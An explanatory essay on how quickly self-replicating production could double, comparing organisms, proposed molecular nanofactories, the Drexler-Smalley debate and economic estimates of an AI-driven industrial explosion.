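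Living things are often inefficient. Rubisco, the enzyme that plants and algae use to capture carbon dioxide, handles only a few molecules a second and sometimes binds oxygen instead. In Shulman's much larger-scale example, living things capture about a two-thousandth of the solar energy that reaches the top of the atmosphere, partly because nutrients sink to the bottom of the sea and no plant can build a pump to bring them back. This explains why there is not more life, but not why life doubles at the speed it does.

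The ribosome matters most for doubling time. Bare *E. coli* ribosomes would need at least five minutes to double, and *V. natriegens* already doubles in less than ten, so bacteria built from such ribosomes could hardly become twice as fast. Physics does not obviously rule out a faster ribosome, but it would probably make more mistakes. Engineers would need a different way of building to double much faster than bacteria, and advocates of molecular manufacturing propose one.

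Animals leave much more room for improvement. A fly population takes at least a day to double, about 300 times as long as those bare ribosomes. Animal ribosomes are larger and slower than bacterial ones, but the difference is far less than 300-fold. The main delay is the week an egg takes to become a working adult. A designer who did not have to grow each body from a single cell might save a good part of that week. The case for beating biology is therefore strongest for things with bodies and moving parts, which matter most for industry. That case is still theoretical, because although engineers have built machines that run and fly faster than any animal, they have not built one that copies itself as a fly does.

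### Whether there is time to find the design

Even if a fast design exists, growth might use up the available energy before anyone finds it. Forethought tries to answer this with a rough calculation. It estimates that 5% of the sunlight reaching Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots at 100 watts each, about a billion times as many as manufacturers had ever built. Production usually gets cheaper with experience, and in Forethought's middle case the doubling time falls tenfold for every thousandfold increase in production. A billionfold increase would therefore shorten it from a year to about nine hours, or to about six days in the slow case.

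The fast case gives a doubling time of less than a second, which is absurd for anything the size of a robot. The calculation extrapolates past cost trends and includes no physical limit on how fast a robot can be built, so it cannot show where the trend would stop.

It also starts from a very small base, the fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots that existed. An industrial explosion has to double mines, power plants and factories as well, and the world already has a great many of those. Forethought estimates that world energy use has room to grow by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. If energy use grows in step with capital, that much growth would shorten a one-year doubling time to between two and a half and five weeks in the middle case and to two or three months in the slow case, which is closer to the rat's doubling time than to the fly's.

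### What an existence proof settles

One fast organism, even an unusual one, is enough to refute the claim that doubling in days is impossible. Rats need six weeks and humans 18 years, but this does not show that anything as capable must be as slow, because faster designs may exist that evolution never produced.

In the comments on Forethought's note, a reader argued that solar panels take one to four years to generate the energy used to make them, and that this sets a hard limit on how fast any factory that runs on them can double. Another replied that duckweed also runs on sunlight and doubles in days, so no physical law requires the process to take a year. The first reader mostly agreed, but then objected that a panel that could do this in days would have to take very little energy to make, and might be too flimsy to survive a windstorm. The duckweed example doesn't answer that objection,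 because duckweed lies flat on still water.

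## The view that molecular manufacturing could double in hours

Molecular manufacturing depends on mechanosynthesis, which means pressing reactive molecules against a workpiece so that each one bonds where the designer wants it. In a cell, by contrast, amino acids drift to the ribosome through water, and the finished protein folds by itself. Advocates expect machines that hold every part from start to finish to work much faster than cells and to build with harder materials such as diamond.

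The idea goes back to the physicist Richard Feynman's 1959 talk. As Freitas and Merkle recount, he imagined a machine shop that builds a quarter-size copy of itself, which builds a copy a quarter of that size, and so on down to tools small enough to handle atoms. The engineer Eric Drexler later proposed starting from molecules instead and estimated how fast the resulting machines could copy themselves. His estimates and most of those that followed lie between a quarter of an hour and half a day. All are calculations, because nobody has built any of the machines.

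### The designs and their copying times

Drexler's first estimate, in *Engines of Creation* (1986), was for a replicator smaller than a cell. Freitas and Merkle quote the passage at length. An arm that places atoms would contain about a million of them. Several more arms, a tape reader, chemical processors and a simple computer would bring the total to less than 150 million atoms, which Drexler raised to a billion to be safe. Fast enzymes process almost a million molecules a second, so he assumed the arm could place a million atoms a second. At that speed, the replicator could copy itself in 1,000 seconds, or about 17 minutes. One replicator would become 68 billion in ten hours, and in less than a day the copies would weigh a ton.

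Only the enzyme's speed has been measured. An enzyme repeats one reaction on identical molecules, whereas the arm has to move to a new site each time and sometimes change tools.

In *Nanosystems* (1992), Drexler replaced the floating replicator with a desktop factory weighing about 1 kilogram, which would turn a solution of small organic molecules into 1 kilogram of products an hour. Freitas and Merkle note that it could therefore copy itself in about an hour if it could make all its own components. The book's own summary gives a more cautious figure of under 10,000 seconds (2.8 hours) for production systems to double the capital stock, according to a list of its claims that Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, compiled for a review of the field.

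*Design of a Primitive Nanofactory* (Phoenix, 2003) gives more detail about everything except the chemistry. Its tabletop factory would weigh 9.4 kilograms, draw about 200 kilowatts and make 4 kilograms of diamond-like product in each three-hour cycle. At that rate it would produce its own mass in about seven hours. Phoenix allowed another cycle because radiation would damage some of the machinery during the work, and concluded that the factory could copy itself in three or four cycles, or 9 to 12 hours.

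That result depends on the three-hour cycle, which Phoenix took from an assembler that Ralph Merkle had designed on paper. Merkle calculated that his device would need 28 hours to place a billion atoms, because it received its instructions through pressure pulses in the surrounding fluid. Without that restriction, it could run ten times as fast. Merkle later told Phoenix that a hundred times as fast should be possible with care. Phoenix called his choice of three hours "plausible, though not defensible". His factory would copy itself in under an hour at the fastest of these speeds and in five days or more at the slowest.

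| Design | Mass | Output per hour | Power | Time to copy itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's replicator (1986) | 2 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 7 × 10⁻¹⁷ kg | 10⁻¹¹ watts* | 17 minutes |
| Drexler's factory (1992) | 1 kg | 1 kg | 140 kilowatts* | 1 hour |
| Phoenix's factory (2003) | 9.4 kg | 1.3 kg | 200 kilowatts | 9–12 hours |
| Merkle's factory, as extended in 2004 | 260 kg* | 580 kg* | 80 megawatts* | 27 minutes |

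The starred power figures assume that the other designs use as much energy as Phoenix's, 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of product. Freitas and Merkle describe the last factory only by volume, so its starred masses assume a density of 16 kilograms per cubic metre, the lowest that Phoenix gives for his own factory.

Freitas and Merkle also designed a free-standing assembler, which is far slower than anything in the table. By their count it contains 195 million carbon atoms, which gives it a mass of about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. They compare its speed with a trend line for living things, which predicts a copying time of about 13 minutes at that mass. They write that the assembler would have to become at least a thousand times faster to catch up with biology, which implies a copying time of nine days or more.

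The 1,000-second replication time in the same book is therefore an assumption about later machines, not a result for the machine the book works out. The book also says that a millionfold expansion would take about 2.5 days at that pace, but this requires only 20 doublings, which at 1,000 seconds each would take 5.6 hours.

### Why small machines should be fast

The main reason to expect such speeds is a simple scaling law. Suppose that the parts of a machine always move at the same speed, whatever their size. An arm one-tenth as long then has one-tenth as far to go, so it completes each motion in one-tenth of the time. If the arm handles parts in proportion to its own size, and L is its length, then:

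- time per motion ∝ L
- mass handled per motion ∝ L³
- mass of the arm ∝ L³
- throughput per kilogram ∝ L³ / (L × L³) = 1/L

A tonne of small arms handles more than a tonne of large ones, although each small arm handles very little. In a 2003 exchange with the chemist Richard Smalley, which Baum introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (2003), Drexler extrapolated the law, writing that shrinking a factory's moving parts a millionfold would multiply its output per kilogram by a million.

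The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, where Phoenix was director of research, arrived at a much larger figure by arguing that productivity rises with the inverse fourth power of size. This follows if every tool, large or small, places one molecule at a time. The mass placed per motion then stays fixed, while motions per second rise as 1/L and the tool's mass falls as L³, so throughput per kilogram is proportional to 1/L⁴. Shrinking a tool from 10 centimetres to 100 nanometres would raise its relative output by a factor of 10²⁴, and it could then make its own mass in 100 seconds.

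The arithmetic is right, but it starts from a ten-centimetre tool that places single molecules and would need about 3 × 10¹⁸ years to make its own mass. Ordinary factories instead handle parts of roughly their own scale, so the 1/L law is the relevant one for a comparison with present industry.

This scaling assumes that speed stays constant, which is partly a design choice. Friction limits that choice, because small machines have far more sliding surface per kilogram than large ones. Phoenix notes that the power lost to drag in a gas rises with the square of the speed, so running ten times as fast takes a hundred times the power. Drexler's arm would move much more slowly than the scaling allows, possibly because of friction. It would be about fifty million times shorter than a human arm, so moving a million times a second would correspond to a human arm moving about once a minute.

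The arm would need 17 minutes to copy the whole replicator, although it contains only a million atoms and could build another arm in one second. Nearly all the rest of the time goes into the computer, the other machinery and the large margin that Drexler added. Ribosomes also take less time to copy than the cells around them.

### From a nanometre to a metre

A single fabricator is too slow to make anything large. Phoenix calculates that one placing a million atoms a second would need more than a billion years to build a gram of product. A factory would need enormous numbers of fabricators and a way to join what they make.

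Convergent assembly joins small parts into larger ones in successive stages until the product is full-sized. In the version that Freitas and Merkle adapt from Merkle's work, each stage joins eight blocks into one that is twice as long, wide and high. Starting from blocks a nanometre across, 30 stages produce a block about a metre across, because 2³⁰ is about a billion.

They assume that handling a one-nanometre block takes 100 nanoseconds, and that the time rises in proportion to the block's size.

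| Stage | Size of the finished block | Time to assemble one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 nanometres | 0.2 millionths of a second |
| 10 | 1 thousandth of a millimetre | 0.1 thousandths of a second |
| 20 | 1 millimetre | 0.1 seconds |
| 29 | Half a metre | About 50 seconds |
| 30 | 1 metre | About 100 seconds |

The smaller stages can keep the larger ones supplied. The final module takes 100 seconds to assemble eight half-metre blocks. Four half-metre modules feed it, each making a block in 50 seconds, so together they make eight in 100 seconds. Sixteen quarter-metre modules feed those four, and the pattern continues down to the nanometre blocks.

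If a module can start work as soon as it has the first four of its eight blocks, the delay from an empty factory to the first finished product is:

100 + 50 + 25 + 12.5 + … = about 200 seconds

Together, the stages before the last take only as long as the last one. If each module has to wait for all eight blocks, all the stages together take 300 seconds. After that, a factory running at full speed delivers a cubic metre of product every 100 seconds. The factory would fill about 16 cubic metres, so Freitas and Merkle estimate that it could replace itself in 16 times 100 seconds, or 27 minutes.

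The large stages are the most believable part of the scheme, because ordinary robots could join eight half-metre blocks in 100 seconds. But the largest stages also take the most time, and an industry has parts much bigger than a metre. Ten more stages would produce a structure a kilometre long. By the same rule, the last stage would take 30 hours and the whole sequence about two and a half days. Builders could shorten this by working on many sections at once instead of lifting whole halves of the structure into place, so the estimate is a reason for caution about extending the scheme to larger structures, not a lower limit on construction time.

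Merkle's calculations start with ready-made nanometre blocks. Phoenix included the making of the blocks, which takes almost all the time in his factory. Joining 200-nanometre blocks into a cube about 10 centimetres across takes 19 stages but only seconds. Making the blocks takes three hours, because each contains about 1.4 billion atoms and each fabricator places only about 130,000 a second. The assembly stages could handle a much faster supply of blocks, so the copying time depends on how quickly the smallest machines can do chemistry, which is the part of the proposal with the least evidence behind it.

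### Heat and power

Most of the energy such a factory uses becomes heat. Phoenix allowed up to 4,000 zeptojoules (10⁻²¹ joules) per atom for friction and moving the control rods, 1,000 for the chemistry and 1,000 for computing. He rounded the total up to 10,000, or 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram of diamond. If forming each new bond turns one bond's worth of energy into heat, as Freitas and Merkle assume for their own assembler, the chemistry alone takes at least about 16 kilowatt-hours per kilogram. They judge that assembler very inefficient, so it would use much more.

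Phoenix's factory would give off 200 kilowatts of heat, as much as a hundred electric heaters, in about half a cubic metre. He would remove it with a fluid carrying tiny capsules of ice, which absorb a lot of energy as they melt. Slightly less than 2 litres a second would be enough, but the fluid is hard to push through channels a thousandth of a millimetre wide. The pressure required rises with the square of the channel's length, so Phoenix divided the factory into eight slabs with separate supplies, which cut the pressure drop to about 6 atmospheres. On these figures, cooling doesn't rule the design out.

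Heat is a bigger problem for Merkle's factory. At Phoenix's energy use per kilogram, making a 3.5-tonne cubic metre of solid diamond every 100 seconds would release about 17,000 megawatts of heat. Removing it would take nine factory volumes of icy coolant every second, so the 27-minute figure is not credible for solid products. If the products were as light as Phoenix's mostly empty factory, the heat would fall to 80 megawatts and the coolant flow to less than a cubic metre a second, which is at least conceivable.

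There is a general relation behind these examples:

heat per kilogram of factory = energy needed to make a kilogram / copying time

If the energy used per copy stays the same, halving the copying time doubles the rate at which each kilogram of machinery must shed heat. A factory can copy itself quickly and stay cool only if it wastes very little energy per atom.

Power supply would also limit this growth. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 trillion watts. If Phoenix's factories doubled every 12 hours, starting from one, they would need all of it after 24 doublings, or 12 days. They would then weigh about 160,000 tonnes in total, less than a large steelworks makes in a month.

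Beyond that point the power supply has to double along with the factories. Phoenix thought that a solar collector made in his factory could generate as much energy as it took to make in a few days. If it takes three days, a system powered by such collectors cannot double in less than 2.1 days, however fast its factories are. At 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, and with the desert sunlight and roughly 50% conversion efficiency that Phoenix assumed, a collector can meet that three-day figure only if it contains no more than about 50 grams of manufactured material per square metre, which is lighter than office paper. The concern about windstorms raised by a reader of Forethought's note would also apply to collectors this light. Molecular manufacturing might double in hours while it can draw on an existing power grid, but by Phoenix's own numbers doubling would take days once it had to build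 its own power supply.

### Feedstock, joints and misplaced atoms

Drexler's factory takes in a solution of small organic molecules, then sorts and orients them. The sorting has to be extremely accurate. A solution with one wrong molecule in a million would be very pure by the standards of ordinary chemistry. But if each molecule supplies one atom, each of Phoenix's 200-nanometre blocks would still receive about 1,400 wrong molecules. Two sorters in a row, each letting through one contaminant in a thousand, would reduce that to about one wrong molecule per 700 blocks. The problem looks solvable, but the sorters and the chemical plant that makes the solution add to the machinery that has to be copied.

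Phoenix's 9.4 kilograms does not include that plant. A blogger, selenite0, thought that the basic design could be made to work but disputed the fast copying because the design would need a great deal of supporting equipment. This objection does not refute the figure of 9 to 12 hours for the factory alone, but it does mean that the whole system could take much longer to double.

Blocks are easier to join than one might expect, because Phoenix designed ridges that expand and lock when two faces meet, so the machinery needs neither great force nor perfect alignment. But small objects stick together, as Feynman foresaw. According to Phoenix, 100 square nanometres of touching surface hold as firmly as 1 square nanometre of solid diamond. This helps with his largest blocks, since less than a square millimetre of contact can carry their weight, but the smallest blocks may be harder for a gripper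 to release than to pick up.

Placement errors are more serious. In a popular account from 1991, Drexler wrote that an assembler could keep errors down to one in a trillion, so that even large products would have only a few atoms out of place. A kilogram of diamond contains 5 × 10²⁵ atoms, so at that rate about 50 trillion would be out of place. This would hardly matter in a solid beam, but even one misplaced atom might matter in a working mechanism.

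The effect on output has a sharp threshold. Suppose one of Phoenix's 200-nanometre blocks takes one operation per atom to build, and any error ruins it.

| Errors per operation | Blocks without an error |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | About 1 in 1.2 million |
| 1 in a billion | About 1 in 4 |
| 1 in 10 billion | About 87 in 100 |

At the first error rate, the factory would produce almost nothing but scrap, while at the last it would lose little speed. Yet Freitas and Merkle report that *Nanosystems* allows one error in 100 million for a first, minimal assembler. That device would contain only about 20 million atoms, so most copies would have no errors. The book gives one in 10¹⁵ as the expected rate for mature systems.

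Inspection could relax the requirement. A part of a million atoms, made with one error per 100 million operations, is faulty only 1% of the time. If a factory could find and discard the faulty parts before joining the rest, it could build sound blocks with little waste. Phoenix's design can't easily do this, because it avoids sensors wherever possible and has no way to repair anything. It relies instead on low error rates and spare machines. Each module contains 4,930 spare fabricators alongside 8,192 working ones, mainly to replace those that radiation damages. The factory must copy the spares too, which is one reason it needs more than two cycles to reproduce itself.

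Even if all this works, owners may not want the fastest machines. In *Nick Szabo's Papers and Concise Tutorials*, Szabo pointed out that the trillionth copy of a product will not bring in much revenue. He expected designers with more speed than they need to give up orders of magnitude of efficiency for machines that can make many different things. A machine industry that has to build everything it contains would need that flexibility from the start. Phoenix also chose flexibility over speed when he rejected molecular mills, which are faster than programmable arms but perform only one operation at each station.

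### The dispute between Drexler and Smalley

Smalley, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering football-shaped carbon molecules, did not believe any of these machines could exist. In a 2001 article in *Scientific American*, he gave two reasons, which he called the problems of fat fingers and sticky fingers. The first was that an assembler that controls every atom in a reaction would need many tiny fingers in a space too small to hold them. The second was that the atoms would stick to the fingers.

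Drexler replied that nobody had proposed such fingers. An assembler would position a whole reactive molecule, whose atoms stay in place because they are bonded to their neighbours. Ribosomes and enzymes already guide reactions without gripping single atoms.

Smalley then made the better argument that an assembler working like an enzyme would need water, and so could not make anything that water destroys. Living things have never made a crystal of silicon, steel, or most of the other materials modern technology depends on. An assembler that worked without water would need a whole new chemistry, and Smalley asked Drexler what that chemistry was.

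Drexler argued that making materials without enzymes was not so new, since chemists already make metals, semiconductors, diamond and nanotubes that way. His factory would add control over where the molecules meet. In a liquid they collide at random, so a chemist has to find conditions in which only the right collisions lead to a reaction. A machine that keeps the molecules apart until they reach the right place would prevent most of the wrong reactions. He calculated that suitable reactions could then run a million times a second, as reliably as switches in a computer.

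In his last letter, Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to move past one another along a particular path, he argued, and a robot arm controls only a few of the directions they can move in. He thought very few reactions would work reliably this way.

Baum's magazine printed no verdict, and none of the people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought the exchange had settled the matter. Drexler had the stronger argument about fingers, because his designs didn't use them. Experiments in a vacuum have also undermined Smalley's suggestion that precise chemistry has to happen in a liquid. But Smalley's point about the short list of reliable reactions still stands, and it is directly relevant to copying time. A replicator without enough of these reactions to make all its own parts would fall short of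 closure.

Official reviews were no more conclusive. The US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific error in Drexler's calculations, but judged that nobody could yet predict the speed, error rate or efficiency such systems would eventually reach, which determine the doubling time. Britain's Royal Society was more dismissive and had seen no evidence for such machines in the scientific literature, though Open Philanthropy thought its criticism was aimed mostly at an older version of the idea. The physicist Philip Moriarty told Open Philanthropy that the method would probably work only for a limited range of materials.

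### What experimenters have built

The experimental record begins in 1990, when Don Eigler's group at IBM moved 35 xenon atoms to spell the company's name on nickel at four degrees above absolute zero (Rintamaki 2024, *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*). In 2003 a Japanese group used only mechanical force from a microscope tip to pull single silicon atoms out of a silicon surface and put them back. Silicon atoms in a crystal are bonded to their neighbours, so this was much closer to what Drexler had in mind. A theoretical study in 2008 proposed a full set of tools for building diamond, but by 2024 no published experiment had directly followed it up.

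Progress resumed in 2026 with the inverted-mode scanning tunnelling microscope. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat sample. In the inverted mode, the workpiece is on the moving probe and specially made tool molecules stand on the flat surface. *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM* (2026) reports using this instrument to build carbon structures at chosen sites on hydrogen-coated silicon, with control over the bonds as well as the positions. Most earlier work of this sort had produced flat structures. Machines need parts that rise from the surface, and to build these, experimenters must react new fragments with the ones they have already placed.

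A second experiment, described in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication* (2026), used molecular tools both to add atoms and to remove them. It produced arrangements of carbon and silicon that nobody had reported before, and the experimenters only had to choose a spot and move straight in and out. That is some evidence against Smalley, who thought that simple motions would usually give the wrong product. The list of building blocks is still short, and the main one is a pair of carbon atoms. Larger blocks and more complicated motions are still to come.

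Automation is also improving. In September 2026, AZoNano's *Scientists Train AI to Build Custom Quantum Materials Atom by Atom* reported that Oak Ridge National Laboratory had developed an AI system that can manipulate individual molecules to build materials. This saves skilled operators time, but it doesn't make the microscope smaller, and the microscope is slow mainly because of its size. As Freitas and Merkle point out, placing each part may require moving and turning components far larger than the part.

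Rintamaki divides progress towards molecular manufacturing into five steps: any mechanosynthesis, a three-dimensional structure, a motor, an assembler, and an object large enough to see. Experimenters have achieved the first step and started on the second. In 2024 he found no motor made by mechanosynthesis, and he was sceptical of the last step even if assemblers are built.

No experiment has come near the million atoms a second that Drexler's replicator assumes. At that rate, his minimal assembler, which has 20 million atoms, would take 20 seconds to build. A microscope that added a pair of carbon atoms every minute without a mistake would need 19 years. Nor has any experiment tested the error rates that a factory would need, since even measuring a rate of one failure in 10 billion requires tens of billions of attempts.

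A first working fabricator would close much of that gap because it could build the next ones. Phoenix calculated that going from one fabricator to his tabletop factory would take 56 rounds of building, each doubling the capacity of the one before. That is about 250 to 300 three-hour cycles, or roughly 40 days of continuous work, if every design is right the first time.

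## The view that the estimate should start from industrial capital

Unlike flies and molecular assemblers, existing machines already make steel, power stations and computer chips. Several authors therefore start their estimates from these machines and ask how long they would take to reproduce themselves if robots did the work. With present methods, this would take about a year.

### From one ratio to a whole economy

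The economists Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, reduce the problem to "how many machines a machine can build per year". If that number is A, owners reinvest a share s of output, and a fraction d of the stock wears out each year, then:

λ = s × A − d

Davidson and Hadshar roughly estimate A by dividing a year's US manufacturing output by the value of the sector's capital. Before any adjustments, the capital is worth about two years of output, so A is about 0.5. Their note gives the amounts in billions of dollars, but the correct unit must be trillions. The Economic Report of the President's *Gross domestic product (GDP) by industry, value added, in current dollars* (2025) puts the sector's value added at $2.68 trillion in 2022, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross Domestic Product* (2026) has since revised that to $2.67 trillion. Two years of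 this output would put the capital at about $5.4 trillion.

This is a crude guide, because much of what manufacturers make is not machinery, and they rely on other industries to build and supply their plants. Non-durable goods such as food, fuel and medicines made up $1.28 trillion of the 2022 figure, or nearly half. Construction, mining and electricity count as separate industries. A better estimate has to include everything a factory depends on.

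Binder attempts this in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series that also contains the solar-panel calculation described earlier. He uses the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 398 industries buys from the others, along with figures for the equipment and buildings each one holds. If nobody consumes anything, the following must balance for every good:

yearly output = amount used up in production + replacement of worn-out capital + λ × stock held as capital

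The mathematician John von Neumann showed how to calculate the highest rate at which an economy can expand its output of all goods at once. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain that rate.

The mix of capital affects λ. Suppose $1 of machine tools makes $1 of machinery a year, which on its own would allow a λ of 1. Making that machinery also takes 20 cents' worth of electricity. Power stations cost $3 for each $1 of electricity they supply a year, so the economy needs another 60 cents of capital. A dollar of yearly output then has to reproduce $1.60 of capital, so λ falls to 0.625 and the doubling time rises from 0.69 to 1.1 years.

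The method has had some success in forecasting. Binder's *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), a summary for general readers, recounts that Wassily Leontief, who developed the tables, used them in 1945 to project US steel needs for 1950 and came within a couple of percentage points. But that forecast covered five years of ordinary growth, and a doubling every year would put far more strain on the same ratios.

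### About a year with the methods of 2017

Binder first assumes that robots and computers replace every worker while production methods stay as they were in 2017. A robot body costs $30,000 and works around the clock, and a $425,000 share of a data centre does the cognitive work of more than a hundred workers. The table gives his growth rates as doubling times in years. Each row keeps the assumptions of the rows above it.

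| Assumption added | Plants run as today | Round-the-clock shifts | No stoppages at all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 1.1 | 0.82 | 0.50 |
| Robots and computers cost money | 1.2 | 0.88 | 0.55 |
| Mines and wells need twice the capital | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| Equipment takes 1 month to enter service, buildings 6 months | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.73 |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

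He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two columns, since robots can work every hour of the week but equipment still has to cool and cutting tools still wear out. Before consumption, that means a doubling time of 0.75 to 1.2 years. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

At a wage of $30 an hour, the robot would pay for itself in six weeks, far less than the time the economy takes to double. But robots make up only 1.4% of output in the fastest-growing mix, compared with 19.5% for construction and 17.1% for machinery, so cheaper robots would shorten the doubling time only a little. A tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would lengthen it from 0.88 to 1.5 years, according to Binder's tables, although he writes in his summary that such a rise would make no significant difference.

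Energy is a bigger weakness in the one-year figure. Binder calculates that building enough capital for an economy four times the present size would largely exhaust the world's oil reserves. The row for mines and wells is supposed to cover a switch to renewable power as well as poorer ores, but when he models that switch directly, the doubling time is 1.5 years with solar panels and four hours of battery storage, or 1.4 years with nuclear power, before counting construction delays. Binder agreed with a reader's objection that four hours of storage is too little for a reliable supply. The one-year estimate therefore depends on fossil fuels. In his summary, Binder puts the doubling time without them closer to two years.

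Metals matter less, because mining is only about 1% of output. Trammell and Korinek consider a more general limit, in which land and other natural resources stay fixed while machines multiply. These resources now account for less than 5% of income. If that share stayed at 5%, a thousandfold increase in capital would reduce the output of each unit of capital by about 30%, and the doubling time would rise by about 40%.

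### Why the first doubling would take longer

Today's economy has the wrong mix of industries to grow at this speed. Machinery is only 1.1% of US output, and much of the rest is services and consumer goods. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder calculates the fastest way to move from the present mix to the ideal one without letting living standards fall. He measures progress by the output of utilities, because every industry needs energy and the power supply is slow to expand.

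With plants running as they do now, utilities take 4.3 years to double and 1.9 years to double again. Round-the-clock operation cuts the first doubling to 2.4 years, but realistic construction delays raise it to about four. Breaking up existing capital for reuse would save a few months at most, because much of that capital is housing, which is little use for building factories, and people still need most of the rest.

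### Four to eight months with methods chosen for robots

Factories use the methods they do partly because human labour is expensive and borrowing is cheap. Cheap robots and fast growth would reverse both conditions. In the third part of the series, Binder therefore lets firms choose different methods, but only ones used now or in the past. His central estimate is a growth rate of 1 to 2 per year, or a doubling time of four to eight months.

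The most certain saving comes from removing things that only human workers need, such as offices, drivers' cabs and payroll services. With construction delays included, this shortens the doubling time from about 12 months to nine and a half. Three less certain changes bring it to six and a half:

- running average plants more like the best ones
- building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner
- using more labour and less machinery for the same output

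In an economy that doubles every year, it makes sense to build equipment that wears out sooner. Such an economy would grow a billionfold over the life of a machine built to last 30 years, leaving the machine a negligible part of the capital stock. But nobody has measured how far engineers could cut the cost of each type of equipment by making it less durable. Binder used estimates from the AI model Claude for those limits.

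Using older production methods also saves capital. Since 1947, US firms have steadily replaced workers with machines, which raised output per worker but also increased the capital needed per unit of output. As a result, the growth rate that would be possible if labour were free has more than halved. When Binder lets a computer pick the cheapest method from five different years and combines this with the other savings, the doubling time falls below five months. He could compare only 97 of the 398 industries across the years, and for some of those he had to use inflation-adjusted prices rather than tonnes or kilowatt-hours.

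### What a construction delay does to fast growth

Suppose that capital would grow at a rate k if new plant started work at once, but each piece enters service only after a delay L. The plant that starts work today was made when the stock was smaller by a factor of exp(−λL). The growth rate therefore has to satisfy:

λ = k × exp(−λL)

The growth rate also appears in the exponent, so a delay slows fast economies proportionally more. A half-year delay lengthens the doubling time from 0.69 to 0.99 years when k = 1 per year, and from 13 to 73 days when k = 20 per year.

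| Delay before new plant works | Doubling time, k = 1 per year | Doubling time, k = 20 per year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 253 days | 13 days |
| Two weeks | 263 days | 20 days |
| Three months | 310 days | 48 days |
| Half a year | 360 days | 73 days |

More productive machines cannot make up for the delay. Doubling k from 20 to 40 would halve the doubling time if there were no delay, but with a half-year delay the doubling time falls only from 73 days to 57.

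Tesla built its Shanghai car factory in 168 days, which Binder treats as about the best current practice. Builders install some of the materials on the first day and some on the last, so a six-month project ties up its materials for about three months on average. So even if every plant in the fast economy went up as quickly as Tesla's, the economy would take about seven weeks to double rather than two.

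### Nine to 23 days as the limit for a solar grid

In the fourth part of the series, Binder no longer limits himself to existing methods and asks how fast an electricity system could reproduce itself after decades of further engineering, but without molecular manufacturing. His grid uses thin-film panels and other parts that need to last only a year, and batteries that store energy by turning iron ore into iron. The table gives the grid's shortest possible doubling time in days.

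| Grid design | Counting only the grid | Counting its factories too | Counting factories and delays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power used on the spot, no storage | 1.2 | 6.7 | 9.2 |
| Power used on the spot, with storage | 3.0 | 7.3 | 10 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, no storage | 8.5 | 19 | 23 |
| Power sent 1,000 km, with storage | 7.2 | 13 | 16 |

The factories make a large difference because most of them are new when growth is fast. A plant that makes silicon power switches has to run for 151 days before the energy passing through it equals the energy used to build it. If the stock of plants doubles every 13 days, the average plant is only 19 days old, so building the plants adds a lot to the energy needed per switch.

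Binder captures this by splitting the energy payback time into two parts. The first, τ, is the payback time if factories cost nothing. The second is λ × S, where S measures how much energy the factories take to build, so it grows with the growth rate. Growth is as fast as the energy supply allows when:

λ × (τ + λ × S) = 1

For the 1,000-kilometre grid with storage, τ is 10.4 days and S is 154 days squared. Solving for λ gives 0.054 per day, or a doubling time of 13 days. Delays add another three days to the doubling time.

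These results depend on very fast construction. Binder assumes that robots could build most of the plants in two to three weeks and the hottest ones, such as aluminium smelters, in up to five. Claude estimated those times, and most are around a tenth of the time Tesla needed in Shanghai. The conclusion depends less on the design of the factories. If they needed as much capital for their output as today's do, the doubling time for the long-distance grid with storage would rise from 13 days to 32, before counting delays.

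The grid limit applies to the energy supply, and other industries could take longer to double. Even if energy were free, the maximum growth rate of today's economy would rise only from 1.15 to about 1.5 per year, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. The doubling time would fall from about seven months to five and a half. To double in weeks, an economy would have to redesign most of its other machinery as thoroughly as Binder redesigned the grid.

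### Chips, robots and the trouble with averages

Binder thinks mining and smelting could probably keep up with such a grid. He is less sure about vehicles, robots and chips, which need longer supply chains, and he does not calculate a limit for them. One reader thought advanced chips could be the main bottleneck even for yearly doubling, perhaps after the first few doublings. Binder replied that chips require only a small share of the economy's capital, so the industry could start making more of them in advance to cover long production times. He conceded that a bottleneck inside a larger industry might not show up in his tables.

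A doubling time measured in weeks would make that remedy expensive. Advanced chips now take about 90 days to make, and Binder assumes in his estimate for re-chosen methods that AI could reduce this to 30. If the economy doubled every 16 days, it would grow nearly fourfold in those 30 days, so each chip would in effect cost nearly four times as much of the economy's capacity as one made instantly. An economy that used few advanced chips could afford this, but one that put them in every robot might not.

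Although the tables list 398 industries, the official data on capital cover only about 70 broader groups, and each industry takes the average of its group. A chip plant therefore gets the same ratio of capital to output as the rest of the electronics industry, although chip-making equipment is exceptionally expensive. Averaging can also make the growth estimate too low. When Binder used a version with 45 industries, the growth rate for the United States came out 11% lower because that version merged fast and slow industries.

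Even if the average is correct, it describes what plants cost when built at the usual pace. The next plant may cost much more if everyone is building at once and machine-tool suppliers are working at full capacity. Binder's calculation of the transition allows for such shortages, but only between 71 broad industries.

Robots may also be unable to do some work. Binder argues that this would matter less than it seems, because workers who lose their other tasks could take over what is left. If humans still had to do one task in 20, production could grow about twentyfold, or a little over four doublings, before it ran short of human labour, a vitamin part that the machines could not make themselves.

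Vasco Grilo, who shared Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), a podcast interview with Binder, objected more broadly that Binder's work showed that an industrial explosion was possible but gave very little indication of how likely it was. This objection is fair, because a maximum growth rate assumes that owners reinvest as much as they can and that governments let them.

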